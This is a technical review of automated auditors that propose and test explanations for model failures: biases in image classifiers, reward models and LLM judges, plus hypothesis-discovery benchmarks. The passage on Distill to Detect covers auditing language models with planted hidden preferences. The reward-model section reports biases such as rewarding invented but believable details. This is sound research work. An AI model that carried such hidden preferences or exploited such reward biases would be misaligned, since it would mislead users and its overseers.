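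Ghosh and colleagues partly worked around the problem. They gave the language model a table of metadata, instead of sentences, for the mammograms that the classifier had read correctly. The table listed the patient's age, the view, any implant, the site, the machine and technical settings from the image file. The language model proposed biases, and LADDER checked them against the recorded values. Accuracy differed by 19.5% between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients, and by 10% between images that store white as the lowest pixel values and images that store black that way.

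The brightness setting is an example of a cause that no caption would include. It may stand in for the type of machine, since equipment from different makers can store images differently. But the language model didn't have to come up with it, because the table listed it. The table also listed the site and the machine, and neither is among the biases that Ghosh and colleagues report. They may have been harmless for this classifier, or the language model may have chosen age over them. The results don't show which.

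In a real audit, the more serious risk is a remembered cause that turns out to be true. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier depends both on chest drains and on a quirk of one hospital's scanner. An auditor that has read the literature proposes drains, and the test finds a gap as large as the one between 98% and 31%. The team now has a correct explanation of a serious failure, familiar from published work, and may well stop before anyone checks the scanner's effect.

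## How to measure whether a category is proposed too often

An auditor that keeps proposing familiar causes may be right, so a count of its proposals can't show a bias unless we compare it with a count of true causes. For example, SAIA, the agent whose prompt names four categories of bias, concluded that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This explanation falls under setting, a stock category, but it was supported when Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues checked it on real photographs. The detector's average score was 0.49 for photographs that fitted the explanation and 0.07 for those that didn't.

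### Ratio and recall

The comparison needs a set of target models whose causes of failure are known. A researcher sorts both the true causes and the auditor's proposals into categories, and calculates four numbers for each category *k*:

- The proposal share, *p*ₖ, is the number of proposals in *k* divided by all proposals.
- The cause share, *q*ₖ, is the number of true causes in *k* divided by all true causes.
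- The ratio is *p*ₖ / *q*ₖ. A value above 1 means that the category takes up more of the proposals than of the causes.
- The recall, *r*ₖ, is the share of true causes in *k* that the auditor named for the right target model.

Recall is coverage within one category, and overall coverage is the average of the recalls weighted by cause share, *c* = Σ *q*ₖ*r*ₖ.

The following example uses invented numbers. Each of 100 target models has one planted cause, and the auditor proposes four hypotheses for each model. A proposal counts as correct only if it names the actual cause, such as "dim light" and not just "lighting".

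| Category | True causes | Proposals | Ratio | Causes named | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 40 | 80 (20%) | 0.5 | 36 | 90% |
| Lighting | 10 | 100 (25%) | 2.5 | 4 | 40% |
| Gender and skin tone | 10 | 60 (15%) | 1.5 | 8 | 80% |
| Dataset-specific causes | 40 | 160 (40%) | 1.0 | 4 | 10% |
| Total | 100 | 400 | – | 52 | 52% |

The auditor proposes lighting two and a half times as often as lighting's cause share warrants but still misses most of the lighting causes, perhaps because it suggests dim light when the problem is glare. It proposes background half as often as that category's cause share warrants and finds nearly all of the background causes. Someone who looked only at the ratios might tell the auditor to propose background more often, but that could find at most four more causes.

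Taken together, the three stock categories account for 60% of the causes and 60% of the proposals, so their combined ratio is exactly 1. By this measure the auditor has no bias toward stock categories at all. Yet it names 80% of the stock causes and 10% of the dataset-specific ones. The two measures are connected by precision, the share of proposals in a category that are correct:

recall = precision × ratio × (all proposals / all causes).

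For dataset-specific causes, precision is 4/160, or 2.5%, which gives 0.025 × 1 × 4 = 10%. Precision this low is plausible because there are far more possible dataset quirks than lighting problems. An auditor might therefore miss dataset-specific causes simply because it guesses badly, even if it doesn't favour familiar ones.

The categories also need clear boundaries. The bamboo forest behind the landbirds in Waterbirds could count as a background or as a peculiarity of that dataset, and how such cases are sorted changes the numbers in the table. A researcher should set the sorting rules before seeing the proposals.

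A more serious weakness of the ratio is that the experimenter chooses the cause shares. If the same auditor made the same proposals for a set with 25 lighting causes, the ratio for lighting would fall from 2.5 to 1. A ratio from planted causes only compares the proposals with the mix the experimenter chose. To learn whether auditors overuse lighting in practice, we would need the cause shares for a representative sample of real target models, and nobody seems to have them.

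One way to avoid this problem is to compare how often the auditor proposes a category when it contains the cause with how often it does so when it doesn't. Suppose the 100 lighting proposals in the example include exactly one for each target model. The auditor then proposes lighting every time, whether or not lighting is the cause, so the proposal carries no information about the target model, whatever the mix of causes.

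### What longer lists cost

Asking for more hypotheses is an easy way to raise recall. Suppose the same invented auditor gives eight hypotheses per target model instead of four and names ten more causes, four of them dataset-specific. Suppose also that the test step confirms 90% of the true causes proposed and 5% of the false ones.

| | Four proposals each | Eight proposals each |
|---|---|---|
| True causes named | 52 | 62 |
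| Recall of dataset-specific causes | 10% | 20% |
| False proposals | 348 | 738 |
| True causes confirmed, on average | 46.8 | 55.8 |
| False proposals confirmed, on average | 17.4 | 36.9 |
| Share of confirmed findings that are false | 27% | 40% |

The longer list doubles the recall of dataset-specific causes, but four in ten confirmed findings are now wrong. Comparisons of auditors by recall should use lists of equal length. Precision also depends on list length. If a target model has one cause and the auditor proposes four, at least three must be false, so even a perfect auditor would have a precision of only 25%.

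Repeated audits, like long lists, give a common false conclusion more chances to appear. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes open-ended audits of language models with a planted preference, for owls in one case and Fanta in another. The most common false conclusion was a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which the researchers had never planted. It appeared in roughly a quarter of the sessions, and in about 60% of those it was the auditor's only conclusion. At that rate, ten independent sessions would have a 94% chance of producing it at least once. *Distill to Detect* therefore counts how many sessions find the same preference instead of accepting any single positive result.

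This is probably the clearest published case of an auditor returning to the same wrong answer whatever the researchers planted, although it concerns language models and not image classifiers. The answer may not have been entirely wrong, because the target models may have had a mild preference for nuclear energy before anyone changed them. *Distill to Detect* accepts that a positive session can reflect a benign tendency of the model.

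### Planted causes in SAIA's target models

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues built the main test of this kind for vision. They didn't train target models on skewed data. They combined two existing models, one that detects an object and one that checks for a chosen attribute. If the object detector gives a picture the score *d*, the combined target model returns

*d* if the attribute is present, and (1 − *α*) × *d* if it is absent.

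(The paper defines *α* inconsistently, but this version fits its statement that a larger *α* means a stronger dependence.) For example, with *α* = 0.9, a bird detector that depends on beaches might return 0.8 for a gull on the sand but only 0.08 for an equally clear gull in a field. Pictures without the object get a low random score.

The paper gives the number of target models as 130, though its lists contain 131 combinations of object and attribute.

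| Planted attribute | Combinations listed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Age or gender, following a stereotype | 30 | Tie worn by a man |
| Age or gender, reversed | 30 | Tie worn by a woman |
| Setting | 33 | Bird on a beach |
| Colour | 25 | Red bus |
| State of the object | 7 | Vase with flowers in it |
| Material | 6 | Wooden bench |

SAIA is given the object that the target model should detect. To run experiments, it can retrieve the ImageNet pictures that score highest, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and measure how the score changes. It writes a list of hypotheses, tests them, and revises the list until it reaches a conclusion.

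A separate language model then turns that conclusion into descriptions of 20 new pictures, ten that should score high and ten that should score low. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA receives the results and starts another round. In one published run, it first concluded that a teddy bear detector preferred educational settings. The highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the toy, so SAIA narrowed its explanation. It can run for up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

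The main measure, the predictiveness score, uses the same kind of test. It is the share of 20 generated pictures for which the explanation correctly predicts a high or low score, so guessing would give about 50%. SAIA's scores rose over the rounds and ended above those of three other methods, one of which used ten independent agents that did not reconsider their conclusions. Its self-evaluation scores also rose in separate plots for gender, age, colour, state and setting.

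An explanation can predict the scores without naming the right cause. "Classrooms" would predict the behaviour of a detector that depends on children fairly well, because generated classrooms usually have children in them. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4 which of two explanations was closer to the planted one. When the dependence was strong, GPT-4 chose SAIA's explanation over each rival's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, which is only slightly better than chance.

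Ten additional target models each had two attributes planted as causes. When a high score required both attributes, SAIA found both in four of five models. When either was enough, it found both in only one of five, and the researchers suspect that it stopped after finding the first. The MAIA-style agent, which doesn't reconsider its conclusions, found both in none of the ten.

### Whether those causes are unfamiliar

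Nearly all of SAIA's planted attributes are stock categories. Age, gender and setting clearly are, and colour and material are close to texture, which also recurs across the literature. The few that describe an object's state, such as an open umbrella or a flying kite, are easy to guess from the object. None of the attributes could arise from how someone collected a dataset, because SAIA planted them without training the target models on a skewed dataset.

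The best evidence on whether a language model's expectations affect its explanations comes from target models whose dependence on age or gender reverses the stereotype. SAIA's explanations predicted these models' scores less well than the scores of models that followed the stereotype, though the explanations still improved over the rounds. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues say the language model's own biases may restrict its hypotheses and probably explain the gap.

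The gap for reversed attributes could also come partly from the image generator used in the test step. When asked for a person wearing a tie, it almost always drew a man, so an agent would rarely see a tie on a woman unless it requested one. In a separate experiment, the researchers controlled how often the generator drew men and women. SAIA always found that a tie detector depended on the wearer being a man, but it needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men. A gender dependence can therefore be harder to find when the pictures rarely vary in gender, even for an auditor that has gender on its list.

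A reversed attribute also belongs to a familiar category, even though its value is surprising. An auditor that checks every target model for gender effects can discover that a tie detector gives higher scores to women, but checking for gender won't reveal reliance on a supplier's watermark.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues measured how varied SAIA's hypotheses were. The hypotheses proposed for each target model had an average similarity of 0.073, compared with 0.094 for the planted explanations for different target models, so SAIA's lists were slightly more varied. This doesn't rule out overuse of stock categories, because an auditor could propose lighting, gender and background for every target model, and the hypotheses within that repeated list would still be varied. The paper doesn't report how often SAIA proposed each category, but the researchers already have the hypotheses, so sorting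 them by category and calculating the ratios would take little extra work.

Newer tests still plant causes from familiar categories. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted gender, age and race biases in language models that answer medical questions. The models diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, choose aggressive treatment for young patients and recommend low doses for Asian patients. An agent then tries to discover these biases.

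They also found that an auditor's success depended on how well the altered model had kept its other abilities. In an earlier set of models with planted rules about buying cars, training on one-word answers had left a model unable to explain its decisions, which made the audit less successful. Low recall can therefore come from damage done while planting the cause, as well as from the auditor's proposals.

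### Relations planted in data

Other benchmarks test whether a language model can find a relation planted in a dataset. They involve no target model, but they show more clearly what happens when the answer contradicts expectations.

*HypoBench*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, plants rules in five invented settings, such as elections, college admissions and shoe sales, and shows the language model only written descriptions of the cases. Its score, the discovery rate, combines the share of true features found with how accurately the hypotheses describe their effects. GPT-4o judges both parts. On 100 pairs of hypotheses, it agreed with people about whether a feature had been found 89% of the time, compared with 92% between two people. That is reassuring given the trouble Guimard and colleagues had with automatic matching. But the discovery rate is a form of recall and has no penalty for false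 hypotheses, so it tends to reward longer lists.

Liu, Huang and colleagues also had the models write hypotheses from the task description alone. For the simplest rules, all four models scored above 50% on college admissions and shoe sales but below 20% on elections and personality. The rules for admissions and shoe sales were evidently easier to guess, so a high score on them is weaker evidence of what a model learned from the data.

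The researchers then reversed the admissions rules, so that a rule might admit students with an F in mathematics instead of an A. With few features or shallow decision trees, all of the four models except GPT-4o-mini still recovered the reversed rules. As the rules became more complex, the average discovery rate fell below 15%. Complexity also lowers scores for ordinary rules, so the models' expectations can't account for the whole drop. The combined score also doesn't distinguish between a model that overlooked mathematics and one that noticed it but assumed that good marks help.

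This directly tests a planted relation against common expectation, and the prior seems to matter more when the pattern is hard to see. However, the reversed rules use the same features as the ordinary ones, so they contradict the expected direction within a familiar category, as a tie detector biased toward women would.

OpenHypBench, the benchmark in *Searching for What Matters* (2026), is larger and penalises false proposals. It keeps the column names and each column's typical values from 15 public tables on subjects such as loans, health and online shopping, but replaces the rows with new ones generated from 351 planted mechanisms. For example, a mechanism might make customers more likely to leave once they have gone 47 days without buying anything. Some columns are decoys, which correlate with real causes but have no effect of their own.

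An auditor sees the table and the name of the outcome. To test a proposal, the evaluation program changes the proposed variable inside the hidden rules and measures the effect on the outcome. A proposal counts as true if the claimed direction, conditions and form are right and the claimed effect size is within 10% of the measured value. True proposals count toward precision even if nobody deliberately planted the mechanism. Recall is the share of the 351 planted mechanisms that the auditor found.

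| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HypAgent, the new method | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Language model with a ranking of useful columns | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Language model with summaries and 1,000 rows | 0.18 | 0.33 |

*Searching for What Matters* suggests that the rise in recall from 0.33 to 0.40 with column ranking came mainly from a larger number of proposals. To check this, the researchers compared recall at equal numbers of proposals, up to 25 per table, and HypAgent stayed ahead.

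HypAgent missed 172 mechanisms. In 119 of these cases it found a relevant variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong, and in the other 53 it missed the variable altogether. An image auditor would probably have a different balance of errors, because OpenHypBench supplies 53 to 65 named columns that an auditor can check one by one, while images don't come with named columns for features such as watermarks.

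The planted mechanisms are also conventional by design. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them under an instruction that each must be "plausible in the supplied domain". All the systems in the table above used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same company, so part of their recall could reflect a shared tendency to generate similar mechanisms. Giving Sonnet only the column names would show how large that part is, but the published comparison doesn't include such a run.

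Recall varied with the form of the relation. The stronger systems found between 58% and 84% of the mechanisms that depended on a combination of columns, such as a ratio, but did much worse on simple thresholds. This breakdown groups mechanisms by how a variable acts, so it doesn't separate familiar causes from unfamiliar ones.

Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, try to remove the influence of familiar explanations. They take mechanisms from published papers, attach them to unrelated real datasets, and replace terms that might remind a model of the original account. They score a hypothesis by whether it predicts how the outcome changes under conditions the model never saw. A task counts as hard if a simple baseline that considers one factor at a time gets at least six of ten predictions wrong. The obvious pattern in the data is therefore misleading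 in these tasks, but they don't test whether the answer would surprise someone who knows the subject.

### The comparison that is missing

No published test seems to plant stock causes and dataset-specific causes in otherwise similar target models and count how often one auditor proposes each kind. SAIA's target models have no dataset-specific causes, and the benchmarks with planted relations have no image classifier. Ghosh and colleagues came closest to planting an unfamiliar cause when they drew yellow and red boxes on bird photographs, but their test had no matching stock cause.

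A fair comparison would also need causes that are equally strong and visible. If the familiar cause were a bright beach and the unusual one a faint watermark, a difference in recall might reflect how easily the auditor could detect each cause rather than which causes it tends to propose.

Measuring the auditor's prior separately would help interpret the results. Yang and Shi do this for claims about neural network design. They give a language model only a description of the benchmark and ask for the probability, from 0 to 100, that each claim is true. Real measurements can then show which claims hold. In an image audit, one could ask the auditor, before it sees any errors, how likely lighting is to cause failures. If its answers average 60% but lighting is the cause in only 10% of target models, the auditor overrates lighting. Its lists of hypotheses might still look balanced, for instance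 because the prompt requires one from each category.

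## Methods that bring less familiar causes into the list

A system can add less familiar causes to the auditor's list at several stages. It can draw its first candidates from the target model's errors instead of a language model's general knowledge. It can test the candidates and use the results to write new ones. It can also draft many more candidates than it needs and keep a few, using a rule that favours less obvious causes. Researchers have tried all of these methods, mostly on target models other than image classifiers. The results are encouraging, but the experiments are small or narrow.

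### Keywords from captions of the errors

*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* presents Bias-to-Text, which extracts recurring keywords from a captioning model's descriptions of the errors instead of using a language model to propose causes. Kim, Mo and colleagues apply it to one class at a time and score the keywords with CLIP.

The score of a keyword *a* is

*s*(*a*) = sim(*a*, wrong) − sim(*a*, right),

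where sim is the average similarity between the keyword and a group of pictures, here the ones the classifier got wrong and the ones it got right. The subtraction removes words that fit every picture in the class. For waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85, "forest" 2.27 and "woods" 2.24, while "species" scored −0.09 and "bird" −0.17. (CLIP's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so Kim and colleagues must have multiplied the published scores by some factor, probably 100.)

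A check on the score compared it with a measure of how well the classifier does on pictures that match each keyword. The correlation was −0.95, so a high score went with poor accuracy. This is weaker support than it seems, because both numbers appear to compare CLIP's similarities for the same pictures that the classifier got right and wrong, one as a difference between averages and the other as a ranking. They would therefore correspond closely for almost any word.

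Kim and colleagues used CLIP to classify ImageNet's training pictures and looked at classes that it often mistook for one particular other class. In the best-known result, Bias-to-Text returned the keyword "flower" for ants that CLIP misclassified as bees. One of the captions, "a yellow flower with a black head", failed to identify the ant but still mentioned the flower.

An auditor that knew only the class name "ant" would probably suggest blur, small size or a cluttered background. "Flower" is also a kind of background, so it still falls within the stock categories, but it is far more useful than "background" because it specifies what to vary in a test. The link between bees and flowers is probably not specific to ImageNet, since CLIP presumably learned it from captioned pictures on the web.

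The keywords for Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from countries with different income levels, are harder to guess. A classifier trained on ImageNet did badly on objects from low-income countries, and Bias-to-Text returned "cave" for wardrobes, "bucket" for plate racks and "hole" for toilet seats. Kim and colleagues explain that the wardrobes often stand in dark places that resemble caves, and that the classifier doesn't recognize squat toilets. A person had to interpret these keywords. An automatic test that searched for pictures of wardrobes in caves would have tested the wrong hypothesis.

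Bias-to-Text also returned the keyword "bee" for the class "fly", and the pictures turned out to show bees that were mislabeled as flies in ImageNet. A language model that lists visual attributes would be unlikely to suggest a wrong label as the reason for an error.

Specific keywords can also be more useful than the general category they belong to. CLIP classifies a bird by comparing its picture with short descriptions of each class. When Kim and colleagues added the general backgrounds, water and land, to these descriptions, accuracy on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds rose from 50.3% to 53.7%. Adding high-scoring keywords such as "ocean" instead raised it to 61.7%, while adding keywords with negative scores, such as "bird", lowered it to 45.4%.

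However, the keywords depend partly on the captioning model. Kim and colleagues tried five, and all of them led to "man" for blond portraits, "forest" and "bamboo" for waterbirds, and "beach" for landbirds. Only one led to "rainforest" and "lake". The choice of model therefore matters most for the rarer keywords, and Kim and colleagues suggest combining several models. They also warn that captioning models trained on web pictures may do poorly on medical or satellite images, where an engineer would particularly want help with unfamiliar causes.

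### What a reward model's auditor sees

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers that someone has compared, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. If the reward model gives answers higher scores just for being long, the language model learns to write long answers. Researchers already know that reward models can favour length, certain formats and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which are the stock categories of this field.

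Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, looked for others in Skywork-V2-8B, which was then first on a leading benchmark for reward models. Their auditor suggests attributes that an answer might have, such as a list or a cheerful ending. To test an attribute, another language model rewrites answers so that they have it but otherwise change as little as possible. Two numbers then matter:

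- The reward gap is the average reward with the attribute minus the average reward without it.
- The judge's win rate is the share of pairs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for a human judge, prefers the answer with the attribute. A tie counts as half.

An attribute counts as a bias if the reward gap is above zero and the win rate is below 0.5, meaning that the attribute raises the reward model's score but makes the judge less likely to choose the response.

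To propose attributes, a language model is given several answers to the same question, sorted by reward, and looks for features that separate the high scores from the low ones. Wang and colleagues did not tell it that they were looking for biases in a reward model, because that might have led it to list biases described in its training data. They also reversed the scores, so that the answers the reward model had scored highest appeared to be the worst. This encourages the language model to look for faults in those answers.

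SAIA's prompt, by contrast, names four categories of bias and gives examples. Hiding the purpose seems a sensible way to keep published failure cases off the list, and an audit of an image classifier could easily do the same by labeling the two groups of pictures "set A" and "set B". But Wang and colleagues present hiding the purpose as a precaution and did not include it in their comparison of settings, so we don't know how much it helps.

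### From a typo to triple spaces

The search starts with 64 attributes for each topic and tests them over five rounds. After each round, the system keeps the attributes with the best combinations of reward gap and win rate, and a language model writes four variations of each. SAIA also revises its explanations after testing them, but it works towards one conclusion, whereas this search develops many candidates at once.

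Wang and colleagues ran the search on 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases in seven of them. Ten of the 17 held up for both the reward model and the judge on questions the search had not used. The candidates included ending with "Hope this helps!", quoting a named official without giving a source, and offering a silent version of every idea for a TikTok video.

The most surprising candidate came from questions about the assistant's political opinions. The table shows how the search reached it.

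| Step | Attribute | Reward gap | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than usual between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces wherever one belongs | 0.41 | 0.03 |

This line of attributes began with a typo in one of the sampled answers. Skywork-V2-8B penalised both typos and doubled words, so the first two attributes were not biases. They probably survived because the judge rated them so poorly and the selection considers both the judge's rating and the reward gap. A stricter system that discarded every attribute with a negative reward gap would have dropped the line before it reached spacing.

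The search also turned up an attribute, triple spaces, that the proposer could not have found by comparing the original answers. Wang and colleagues found triple spaces in 0.0% of those answers, so the proposer must have reached the attribute by varying a related idea. Skywork-V2-8B favoured redundant spaces in most, though not all, conversational topics that called for plain text.

Still, the discovery depended on luck, since the search might never have included typography without that one typo. An image audit could likewise depend on whether the sampled errors happen to include a picture with a visible stamp or border.

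A specific attribute can also be part of a broader problem. After the search suggested unsourced quotations from officials, Wang and colleagues wrote a more general attribute by hand: giving false but believable details about an invented event. Its reward gap was 2.52, and the judge preferred such answers in only 16% of pairs. As with "cave" and the wardrobes, a person had to recognise what the proposal was an example of.

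### Planted biases and the value of more rounds

Wang and colleagues planted biases in rewards to learn what the proposal step misses. The biases favored three attributes that a simple program can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. They added a fixed amount *b* to the reward of every answer with the attribute, then added random noise to all the rewards. The noise stood for everything else that affects a reward, so more noise made the planted bias harder to see.

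The proposer still suggested the "Sure" opening when noise almost hid the bias. This helps recall, but it means the rewards had little influence on the proposal. Wang and colleagues conclude that the proposer also suggests attributes that don't separate high scores from low ones. It may list whatever stands out in the answers, or it may already treat such openings as a likely fault. Liu, Yu and He found that labelled examples barely changed GPT-4o's hypotheses, which suggests that the second explanation is worth considering.

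The proposer did best when a fair share of the answers had the attribute and a fair share didn't, and much worse when the attribute was very rare or nearly universal. This makes unusual causes harder to find, because they often affect only a few examples. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact success rates are uncertain. All three planted attributes were also familiar features of style and format, so the test doesn't measure how often the system would find something as odd as triple spaces.

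Wang and colleagues then tested whether several rounds of revision, which they call evolutionary search, work better than flat sampling, where the system writes all its attributes in advance and tests them once. They compared three versions, each of which tested 320 attributes. The flat version started from 64 attributes and asked for four variations of each before running any tests, so it had variety but no test results to guide the variations. The other two versions used three rounds with eight variations of each surviving attribute, or five rounds with four.

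They scored each version by the strength and variety of the biases it found. The score goes through the biases from strongest to weakest and adds

reward gap × (1 − similarity to the closest bias already counted).

For example, if one bias has a gap of 2 and a second has a gap of 1 but a similarity of 0.9 to the first, the total is 2 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.1. Rephrasing the same bias therefore adds almost nothing to the total.

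The five-round version did best, followed by three rounds and then flat sampling. This supports using test results to write new proposals, and the history of the triple spaces makes it plausible. But Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, and only six of the 20 topics produced biases that passed the filters. They say firm conclusions would need more runs.

### A growing list with familiar names

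*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) applies a similar loop to language models that judge which of two answers is better. The search starts from a library of seven known biases. A second language model, the teacher, rewrites the wrong answers to appeal to those biases, and the target model judges the new pairs and explains its choices. The teacher then reads the mistaken explanations and names further biases. A new bias joins the library if rewriting wrong answers to appeal to it raises the target model's error rate on a separate test.

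The loop validated between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven target models, but some were already familiar. The list for one version of Qwen3-8B includes length bias, confirmation bias, stereotype bias and formatting bias, which are all established names. It also includes elaboration bias, explanation bias and information bias, which overlap heavily with length bias. The validation threshold was also low. "Moral licensing" passed because the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three answer pairs out of 620.

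Length may explain most of the effect. On another test set, the rewritten answers raised a Llama model's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate was only 27.9% when Lai and colleagues cut the answers back to about their original length. A Mistral model's error rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7% with the rewritten answers and was 36.1% with the shortened ones. Shortening an answer can also remove whatever the teacher added, so this comparison may understate the other biases.

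Lai and colleagues also replaced the starting library with five social biases (gender, race, pronouns, culture and names). After one round, the new lists contained almost no social biases and again included length bias and confirmation bias. The starting examples evidently don't determine the results. The target models may have these weaknesses, or the teacher may describe most mistakes in the same few terms. A test with a planted, unfamiliar bias could distinguish between these explanations.

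### Scoring claims that other models doubt

In the experiments by Yang and Shi, a language model drafts more claims than it needs and then selects some. The claims concern tabulated machine learning experiments, not a target model's failures. One of the tables, NAS-Bench-201, lists the accuracy of every network in a family of small image classifiers, so a program can check any claim about them exactly.

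Each network repeats a unit with six connections. Each connection carries one of five operations, including "none", which removes the connection. Each claim is that a change to one connection helps more, or less, under a given condition. A claim counts as true if the difference is in the claimed direction and at least two percentage points on all three image datasets. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 are true.

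Yang and Shi want claims that are true but not obvious. Other language models, which form the panel, first rate every claim without seeing any results. A statistical model then converts their ratings into probabilities that fit how often such claims are actually true. The score for a set of claims is

*R* = Σ (*T* − π),

where *T* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's calibrated expectation that the claim is true. *R* is therefore the number of true claims minus the number the panel expected. The table works through three claims. The false one is real, and the other two are invented.

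| Claim | *T* | π | *T* − π |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true claim that the panel expects | 1 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| A true claim that the panel doubts | 1 | 0.20 | +0.80 |
| A 3×3 convolution on connection 2 helps less if connection 0 is absent | 0 | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| Total | 2 | 2.07 | −0.07 |

Two of the three claims are true, but the panel expected 2.07 to be true, so *R* is slightly below zero. If the auditor replaced the false claim with a true one that the panel rates at 0.90, *R* would rise to 1.00. The new claim would not be surprising, so an auditor can raise *R* by avoiding popular mistakes as well as by finding unexpected truths.

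The false claim in the table also shows that whether a claim counts as true can depend on the exact threshold. It has the right direction on all three datasets but misses the two-point requirement on one of them by 0.07 points. Sonnet often proposed it when it simply listed ten claims.

### Drafting 30 claims and keeping ten

The method that worked best calls Claude Sonnet 5.5 twice. In the first call, the model drafts 30 claims. In the second, it keeps the ten that best fit a rule to choose claims it considers at least 55% likely but expects other models to rate below 50%. Another language model wrote this rule while searching for better procedures. Yang and Shi picked the procedure out of 19 evaluations after seeing the results, then tested it on fresh runs.

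The procedure raised *R* by 1.77 per run compared with asking Sonnet for ten claims directly. Precision, the share of claims that are true, rose from 0.79 to 0.83. Yang and Shi tried other ways of choosing ten claims from the same drafts to find out whether the drafting or the selection was responsible for these gains.

| How the ten claims were chosen | *R* per run |
|---|---|
| Direct request for ten claims | 1.10 |
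| At random from the 30 drafts | 1.32 |
| From the drafts, taking one rarely proposed type of claim first | 1.92 |
| From the drafts, using the rule | 2.87 |
| From the drafts, taking those the panel rated least likely | 3.42 |

Drafting 30 claims and choosing at random helped very little, so most of the gain came from the selection. The last row is a useful target but not a fair comparison, because it uses the panel ratings that *R* is based on, which Sonnet did not have access to.

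The rarely proposed type of claim, about two connections that both remain in place, is the most relevant to unfamiliar causes. Only about 7% of all such claims are true. They made up 3% of Sonnet's direct proposals, 10% of its drafts and 20% of the claims it kept. Of those it kept, 77% were true. Sonnet could evidently think of less usual claims and recognise good ones, but it rarely listed them when asked for only ten.

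Yang and Shi also ran a version that drafted 30 claims and kept the ten most likely to be true. Its *R* was 1.96 lower than with the rule, and its precision was almost the same. It kept none of the 76 claims of the rare type in the drafts, although 35 of them were true. GELDA and OpenBias may lose unusual suggestions in a similar way when they keep only the most frequent ones.

In an image audit, auditors could copy the procedure by drafting 30 failure hypotheses and choosing ten that other auditors would be unlikely to propose. This would help most when each test takes a lot of resources. If the auditors can test all 30, they don't need to choose among them.

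### How firm the gain is

The gain of 1.77 has a 90% interval of 1.30 to 2.25 if we treat only the runs as a random sample. But Sonnet repeated many claims, and its 240 kept claims included only 93 different ones. When Yang and Shi also allowed for chance in which claims came up, the interval widened to between 0.38 and 3.30, which is still above zero but leaves the size of the gain very uncertain. Without the ten claims that contributed most, the gain fell to 0.07.

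About 1.04 of the 1.77 came from credit for true claims. The rest came from avoiding false claims, mostly near misses like the one in the table.

The result also depends on whose ratings are used. When Yang and Shi used Sonnet's own earlier ratings instead of the panel's, the gain was 1.25, which was not statistically significant after they accounted for the repeated claims. Sonnet may therefore have selected claims that the panel doubted but Sonnet already considered likely. This distinction matters less for an audit, because a true cause that one auditor knows and others would miss is still worth listing.

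It is also unclear whether Sonnet followed the rule as written. In separate ratings, it rated only 27% of the claims it kept at 55% or higher, compared with 45% of the claims it dropped. When applied to claims drafted by GPT-6 Astra, the same rule beat choosing the most likely claims by 1.08 on NAS-Bench-201, but did slightly worse on HPOBench, a similar table of training settings for a simple neural network.

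### Real, shuffled and missing measurements

Yang and Shi also tested whether evidence improves the claims. GPT designed 100 small experiments, read the results and proposed ten claims. In one control, it received the same experiments with the results shuffled, so that each experiment was paired with another's result. In a second control, it saw the experiments without results.

| Results GPT saw | *R*, NAS-Bench-201 | Precision, NAS-Bench-201 | *R*, HPOBench | Precision, HPOBench |
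|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | baseline | 0.50 | baseline | 0.95 |
| Shuffled | 1.40 lower | 0.19 | 1.42 lower | 0.58 |
| None | 0.89 lower | 0.69 | 0.85 lower | 0.90 |

(The precision figures for the controls follow from the ratios that Yang and Shi report.)

Real results gave the highest *R* on both tables, so the gain can't come only from designing experiments or reading a longer prompt. Shuffled results were worse than no results, so GPT relied on the numbers enough for false ones to mislead it. Flipped labels had little effect on GPT-4o in the study by Liu, Yu and He, but it was an older model working on more familiar subjects.

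On NAS-Bench-201, precision was lower when GPT had real results than when it had none. With the results, GPT made bolder claims, and more of them were wrong. On HPOBench, real results did not lower precision, but a single request for 40 claims, with no experiments, reached almost the same *R* with about two-thirds of the text processing. Measurements clearly informed GPT's claims, but Yang and Shi did not show that they were the most efficient way to improve them.

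On NAS-Bench-201, Sonnet's precision fell from 0.79 to 0.45 when it ran experiments first. In 37% of its claims, it followed results that contradicted its own earlier rating, and 24% of those claims were true, compared with 56% when the results and the rating agreed. Each experiment changed a single network, which often behaved unusually. An auditor that sees a few misclassified photographs could make the same mistake and replace a correct, ordinary explanation with one based on an odd coincidence.

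### When a judge rewards novelty

Relying on another language model's ratings of originality instead of checking the proposals can reduce precision. Yang and Shi had an optimizer search for the procedure whose claims Claude Opus 5.5 rated highest for novelty and quality, then used that procedure with three language models on both tables. The ratings rose in every comparison they made, but precision fell in all six cases, by 46% to 68%. For Opus on NAS-Bench-201, precision fell from 0.87 to 0.28.

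The optimizer's procedure told the language model to avoid two types of claim "because experts find them obvious", but those types were the ones most often true. An auditor told to avoid lighting and background because reviewers find them dull could likewise miss true causes. The ban doesn't explain the whole drop in the share of true claims. On HPOBench, between 35% and 43% of the remaining claims were true, compared with at least 80% of claims of the same type that the models proposed without the procedure.

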